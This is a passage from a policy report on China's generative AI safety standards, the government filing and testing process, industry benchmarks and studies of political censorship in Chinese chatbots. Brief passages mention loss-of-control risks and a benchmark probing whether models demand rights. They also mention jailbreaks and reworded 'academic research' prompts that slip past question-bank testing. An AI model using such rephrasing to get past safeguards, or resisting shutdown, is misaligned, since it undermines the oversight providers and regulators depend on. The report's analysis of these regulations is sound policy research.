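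Only GB/T 45652-2025 keeps the requirement in TC260-003 that providers identify the main intellectual property infringement risks before training and leave out the material concerned. GB/T 45654-2025 has a general rule against infringing intellectual property. Neither standard keeps the recommendation to publish a summary of copyrighted training material.

### The annotation standard

GB/T 45674-2025 is for organisations that run annotation work, often contractors, and companies that buy the results. It separates functional annotation, which is used to train a model to do a task, from security annotation, which is used to train it to answer risky questions safely.

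The final standard changed the draft's best-known number. SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) recommended that security annotations make up at least 30% of annotated fine-tuning data. The final text, SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), recommends at least 3% of all annotated data. CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it translated the draft in October 2025, so English-language accounts may still give the old figure.

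The final text also recommends at least 200 security annotations for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. This total is harder to reach than 3% in a set of 50,000 annotated items, where 3% would be 1,500, but easier in a set of a million, where 3% would be 30,000. Evaluators look up the percentage, but it isn't among the expected results, so a provider that falls short of 3% can still pass.

An organisation must discard a batch of security annotations if more than 5% of them fail review. The standard divides the work among people who annotate, review, settle disputes and supervise. The final version drops the draft's preference for Chinese-made annotation platforms.

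Its worked examples of security annotation are nonpolitical. In one, a user asks where to download pirated software, and the model answer declines, cites copyright law and suggests free alternatives. In another, which falls under the risk of grossly inaccurate content, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the model answer explains why physics rules it out. The unsafe answers appear next to the good ones because some training methods need both.

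### Where the severe risks went

None of the three standards restores TC260-003's clause on long-term risks such as self-replicating AI, so critics have reason to say that China's generative AI standards neglect the most severe risks.

One reply is that TC260 deals with these risks in other documents. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added loss of control to the committee's list of risks, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further by including the prevention of loss of control in one of its five principles and covering the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in an appendix. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could outrun human foresight and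 control.

These frameworks are guidance, not standards of any rank, and have no legal force. GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't refer to them. According to its preface, version 3.0 is meant to build consensus on how to manage AI risks in practice. TC260 clearly still takes loss of control seriously, but a provider can follow all three standards without testing for it. That was also true under TC260-003, because its clause on loss of control was outside the assessment, so deleting the clause removed a statement of concern rather than a working safeguard.

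### Toward binding rules

GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions, it sets rules for visible labels, hidden information in the file and watermark placement. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires labels to follow the national rules and standards, so a provider that ignores GB 45438-2025 breaks the law and also fails to meet GB/T 45654-2025.

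More mandatory standards are on the way. TC260 set up WG9, a working group on AI security, at a meeting in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. At its first meeting, WG9 discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in development. Two of these projects were for mandatory standards.

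The first mandatory project covers human-like companion services. According to 周, the CAC's draft regulation of December 2025 defines these as products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people. The CAC issued the final regulation in April 2026, and WG9's leaders expect approval of the matching standard in April 2027, after substantial revision. The version at the Zhuhai meeting had a basic and an enhanced level. Participants debated whether two levels were enough, how to prevent over-reliance and protect children, and how users could delete what a companion has stored about them.

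The second covers AI agents that run on phones, computers and wearables or in the cloud. The CAC proposed it, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile leads the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, an emergency shutdown, and controls on which tools and system permissions an agent can use. The first three are closer to a binding safeguard against loss of control than anything in the 2025 standards.

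Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection seems the strongest, because the draft covers applications that can use system or local tools to carry out a user's request, which might include a simple assistant that adds calendar entries. Immaturity is a weaker reason to wait, since Framework 3.0 describes agents as moving quickly from specialist to mass use. SESEC's account from spring 2026 gives no approval date for this standard.

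Less formal guidance is moving faster than the national standards. On 29 July 2026 TC260 released draft practice guides on AI browsers and on how agents interact. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) reports a two-week comment period.

TC260 has also proposed a draft method for grading AI applications by risk. Mok (2026) dates the draft to 15 July 2026 in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first describes the application's setting, task, and level of capability and autonomy, then estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The risks fall into five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, effects on thinking together with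 knock-on risks, and ethics.

Under the draft, an application's overall grade is the most severe level it receives in any area, so one with a major risk in the physical world and low risks everywhere else would count as major. The 90% threshold in GB/T 45654-2025, by contrast, still applies to all 31 risks combined. The draft only sorts applications into levels, and its effect will depend on the duties that later rules attach to each level.

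The deadline for comments on the grading draft was probably 13 September 2026, in which case consultation has already closed. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give the year as 2027, probably a misprint, and China Briefing reads the resulting 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. A 2026 deadline would be exactly 60 days after publication, and the draft of GB/T 45654 also had a 60-day comment period, from 23 May 2024 (SESEC) to 22 July (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024).

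## How the standards are used in approval and testing

A company that wants to open its own chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to register its algorithm and file under the Interim Measures. Registration dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. Filing is harder because officials test the model themselves. Bit Wise worked out how the two procedures fit together in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that both duties still apply.

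### One chatbot's way through filing

The clearest official description comes from the city of Guangzhou, which had a guide to filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, by June 2025. A company there first contacts the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form. It then assesses its own model and puts together the papers:

- the completed form and the security assessment report
- the service agreement and privacy policy
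- the rules it gave its annotators
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions

TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 describe how to produce the report, the keywords and the questions.

The company also opens test accounts for the officials. Officials in Guangzhou ask for some accounts with the provider's extra filters on and some with them off. The unfiltered accounts show how the model answers on its own, so a provider can't easily hide a model's bad answers behind a strict keyword filter.

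The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own security tests. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again. If it is satisfied, the application goes to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and conducts a technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails at this stage has to file again. The CAC adds successful services to a public list, and the provider must show the model's name and filing number in its product.

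In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. The Guangzhou guide settles this question for Guangdong province, but practice may differ elsewhere. The guide is also consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated fine-tuning.

The questions officials ask the model are still known only second-hand. Bit Wise's sources all expected content security to be the main concern, and some said the CAC had outsourced the tests to agencies they did not name. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a 2024 press report in which staff at compliance firms said the CAC limits how many questions a model may decline. TC260-003 sets a similar limit, so the official tests probably resemble those in the standard at least in part.

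Applications that call an already filed model directly can use a lighter route called registration. The local CAC office handles it, and in Guangzhou the company doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers, explains that writing prompts or connecting a company's documents to the model normally doesn't change the route. Substantial retraining can mean a full filing, but no public rule defines "substantial". A company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers for the public will usually need a full filing too. A tool for a company's own staff generally needs neither registration nor filing.

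Fine-tuned models make up a large share of filings. Of 201 models on file in Beijing, 109 were fine-tuned from models that had already been filed and 92 were developed independently, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*.

### How many services have filed

The latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. Earlier totals come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 朱 and 吕.

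| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The September and October additions included three services that run on phones and one human-like companion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* mentions more than 6,000 filings, but that number appears to come from the older algorithm registry, where one company can have dozens of entries.

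### Stricter than the text

NetEase, a Chinese technology company, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the written standard requires, according to Bit Wise. It recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, compared with the standard's suggested minimum of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% on questions the model should refuse. That rate allows nine failures in a sample of 300, instead of 15. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some interest in making the process sound demanding.

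Press reports give other numbers. ChinaTalk, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes databases of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Axios, also citing the Journal, gave a figure in 2024 of 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the model to decline. Woo's later Journal article, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, gives a number that matches the standard's minimum. The figures may refer to different things: a company's whole database, its refusal questions, and the smallest acceptable bank. None of the numbers above 2,000 comes from an official document. Many companies probably prepare many more questions than the minimum, but these reports don't show that 70,000 are required.

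### What filing costs

ChinaTalk's reporter posed as a student start-up with a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen and asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao for help with filing. Quotes for a full generative AI filing ranged from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan, or about $2,000 to $11,000. One vendor promised to write the filing documents in 15 working days and offered a full refund if the filing failed, but the client would still have to fix the model. The vendor expected the CAC's review to take about four months.

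ChinaTalk found that reviews typically take two to five months, and a company that has to start again could wait up to a year before launch. That delay is minor for Alibaba but serious for a start-up, especially when a model can become outdated within months.

The city of Beijing has tried to speed up filing. In February 2026 it put its average filing time at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026) reports that four service stations in the city now offer free guidance, security testing and a first check of the filing documents. The city also plans to let the stations handle some registrations themselves, with officials spot-checking the products.

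Many local governments offer companies that have filed grants or cheap computing power, sometimes worth millions of yuan, which lets some companies recover what they spent. The schemes often have conditions, such as local incorporation or a minimum model size, so a small company can't count on this support.

Larger firms sell services beyond paperwork. RealAI offers adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, and BotSmart tests for "ideological alignment". Zhipu AI has said it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before release, which goes beyond the 31 risks. ChinaTalk doubts that demand for this deeper work will grow much unless regulators start asking for it.

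### Registration or licensing?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise compares the two views, which differ on whether the CAC mostly records what companies launch or decides what they can launch.

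The evidence supports Sheehan's view for chatbots that need a full filing. Officials get access to the chatbot before launch, run their own tests and issue a filing number only when they are satisfied. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, by contrast, let a company file up to ten working days after its service began, which is ordinary registration.

Zhang's description fits applications built on filed models somewhat better, because they go through local offices and submit fewer documents. But they must also report before launching. The Guangzhou guide describes the same review sequence for both routes, and 朱 and 吕 describe a company that local officials ordered to correct its failure to complete the procedure, even though the model it used was already on file.

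Enforcement has also become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority. In the first phase, authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is about ten times the number of services and applications on the official lists at the end of April. The total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many products had skipped filing.

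The CAC publishes only approvals, so nobody outside the government knows how often it rejects a model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had filed. But 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch, so the 45% isn't a pass rate.

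### CAICT's tests

The main contribution of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is a separate system of tests that companies enter voluntarily. CAICT is not among the named drafters of TC260-003 or GB/T 45654-2025. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes how the testing system works.

CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018. Its current platform, Fangsheng, named after an ancient Chinese standard measure, covers capabilities, readiness for practical use, and safety. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and Zhipu. Experts interviewed for the survey said that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell a product.

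The safety part of Fangsheng is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT built with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group that CAICT leads. The benchmark has 400,000 questions in Chinese covering text, images and video. The questions fall under social ethics, data leaks, and "bottom lines and red lines", meaning politically sensitive and illegal content. The ethics questions also test whether a model demands rights for itself or expresses hostility to humans, neither of which is among the 31 risks.

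CAICT published the first results in April 2024. It had tested eight models, seven Chinese and one American (Llama 2), with 7,343 questions on 12 subjects, none of them explicitly political. Each model received two scores. The responsibility score counted only accurate and appropriate answers, while the safety score also counted refusals. A model that answered 60% of questions well and refused another 30% would score 60 for responsibility and 90 for safety, so the difference shows how much the model relies on refusing. CAICT did not say which score belonged to which model, so buyers could not use the results to compare products.

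CAICT has continued the benchmark, but with a narrower scope. It added attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in August 2024, and at the end of that year it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models against attacks. The results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks, found that CAICT's was still the most regularly updated.

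CAICT's tests do not appear to count towards filing. The Guangzhou guide doesn't call for a CAICT result, and CAICT and the CAC belong to different parts of the government. A provider could presumably hire CAICT as an outside assessor, since the standard allows one, or attach its score as extra evidence. CAICT could also be one of the unnamed agencies that test models for the CAC, but there is no source for this.

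Its influence on the rules is less direct. Through AIIA, it has collected good practices for managing severe risks, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protecting model weights. It also helps shape industry standards through the ministry's committee, MIIT/TC1.

Another institute under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, as well as 31 risks in five categories, almost certainly those listed in GB/T 45654-2025. Testers would combine human review with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software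 feeds a model large numbers of unusual inputs. This could bring adversarial testing to the 31 risks, but the centre's notice was a call for partners, and the benchmark has no announced role in filing.

### Criticisms of enforcement

Critics point out that providers write and mark their own tests. Officials' separate tests substantially address this problem, especially when officials use unfiltered accounts. But the CAC doesn't publish its questions or results, so outsiders can't judge how good those tests are. The trade in filing services is also a problem, because a vendor who refunds the fee after a rejection has a strong reason to write whatever gets approved, and may know little about the model.

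The lack of required adversarial testing is harder to defend. Bit Wise notes that a model could pass the question-bank tests and still give a forbidden answer to someone who rephrased the question as academic research, although it also found that Chinese models on the market resisted such simple tricks. Providers must also monitor what users type, and many services close a conversation after a refusal. These defences mostly protect hosted chatbots, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

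Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that records of training data are difficult to check. A company could leave material that breaks the rules out of its documents, and an official who sees only those documents would be unlikely to notice. Regulators sometimes look beyond the documents. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling. This shows some pressure on data practices, but it is the regulator's own account of its success.

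A smaller complaint concerns access to the final texts, which were hard to find rather than slow to appear. The news service MLex had copies of the final training data standard and of GB/T 45654-2025 in May 2025, about six months before they took effect. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft training data standard, notes that CSET had not seen a public copy of the final version. The difficulty of finding the texts probably troubled foreign researchers more than Chinese providers.

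### How Chinese models answer sensitive questions

The most detailed comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

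When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

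The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology doesn't explain it. Training data may explain part of it. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after retraining it called China democratic. Western models' answers also varied by language. Raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time. A model can therefore pick up official views from Chinese text without any standard requiring it. But Pan and Xu found that switching language changed refusal rates much less than switching from an American to a Chinese model, so training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

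Regulation is the most likely remaining cause, though Pan and Xu stress that their study doesn't prove it. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the idea that the regulation made companies more cautious, but it is only one model.

The link to the technical standards is even weaker. Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan and Ernie Bot in 2023, before TC260-003 was finalized, and both models already refused a large share of the questions. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model they tested after TC260-003 was released, refused less often than BaiChuan. The standards may have made existing censorship more uniform, but these results give no evidence that the standards increased it. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare models from the same company before and after each standard came into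 force.

Some of the blocking happens outside the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic between the browser and the service for Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. The researchers sent 80 sensitive queries in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each.

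They found filters on users' questions, on search results and on the models' answers. Filters on questions worked very consistently in every service except Baidu's, while filters on answers were less reliable. In some cases a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service replaced it with an error message. The model had produced text that its provider did not want users to see, and an unfiltered test account can reveal this kind of behaviour.

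These filters closely match the keyword lists and classification models in TC260-003, but WeChat and other Chinese services had used similar methods for years before the standard appeared, so the match is not clear evidence of its influence.
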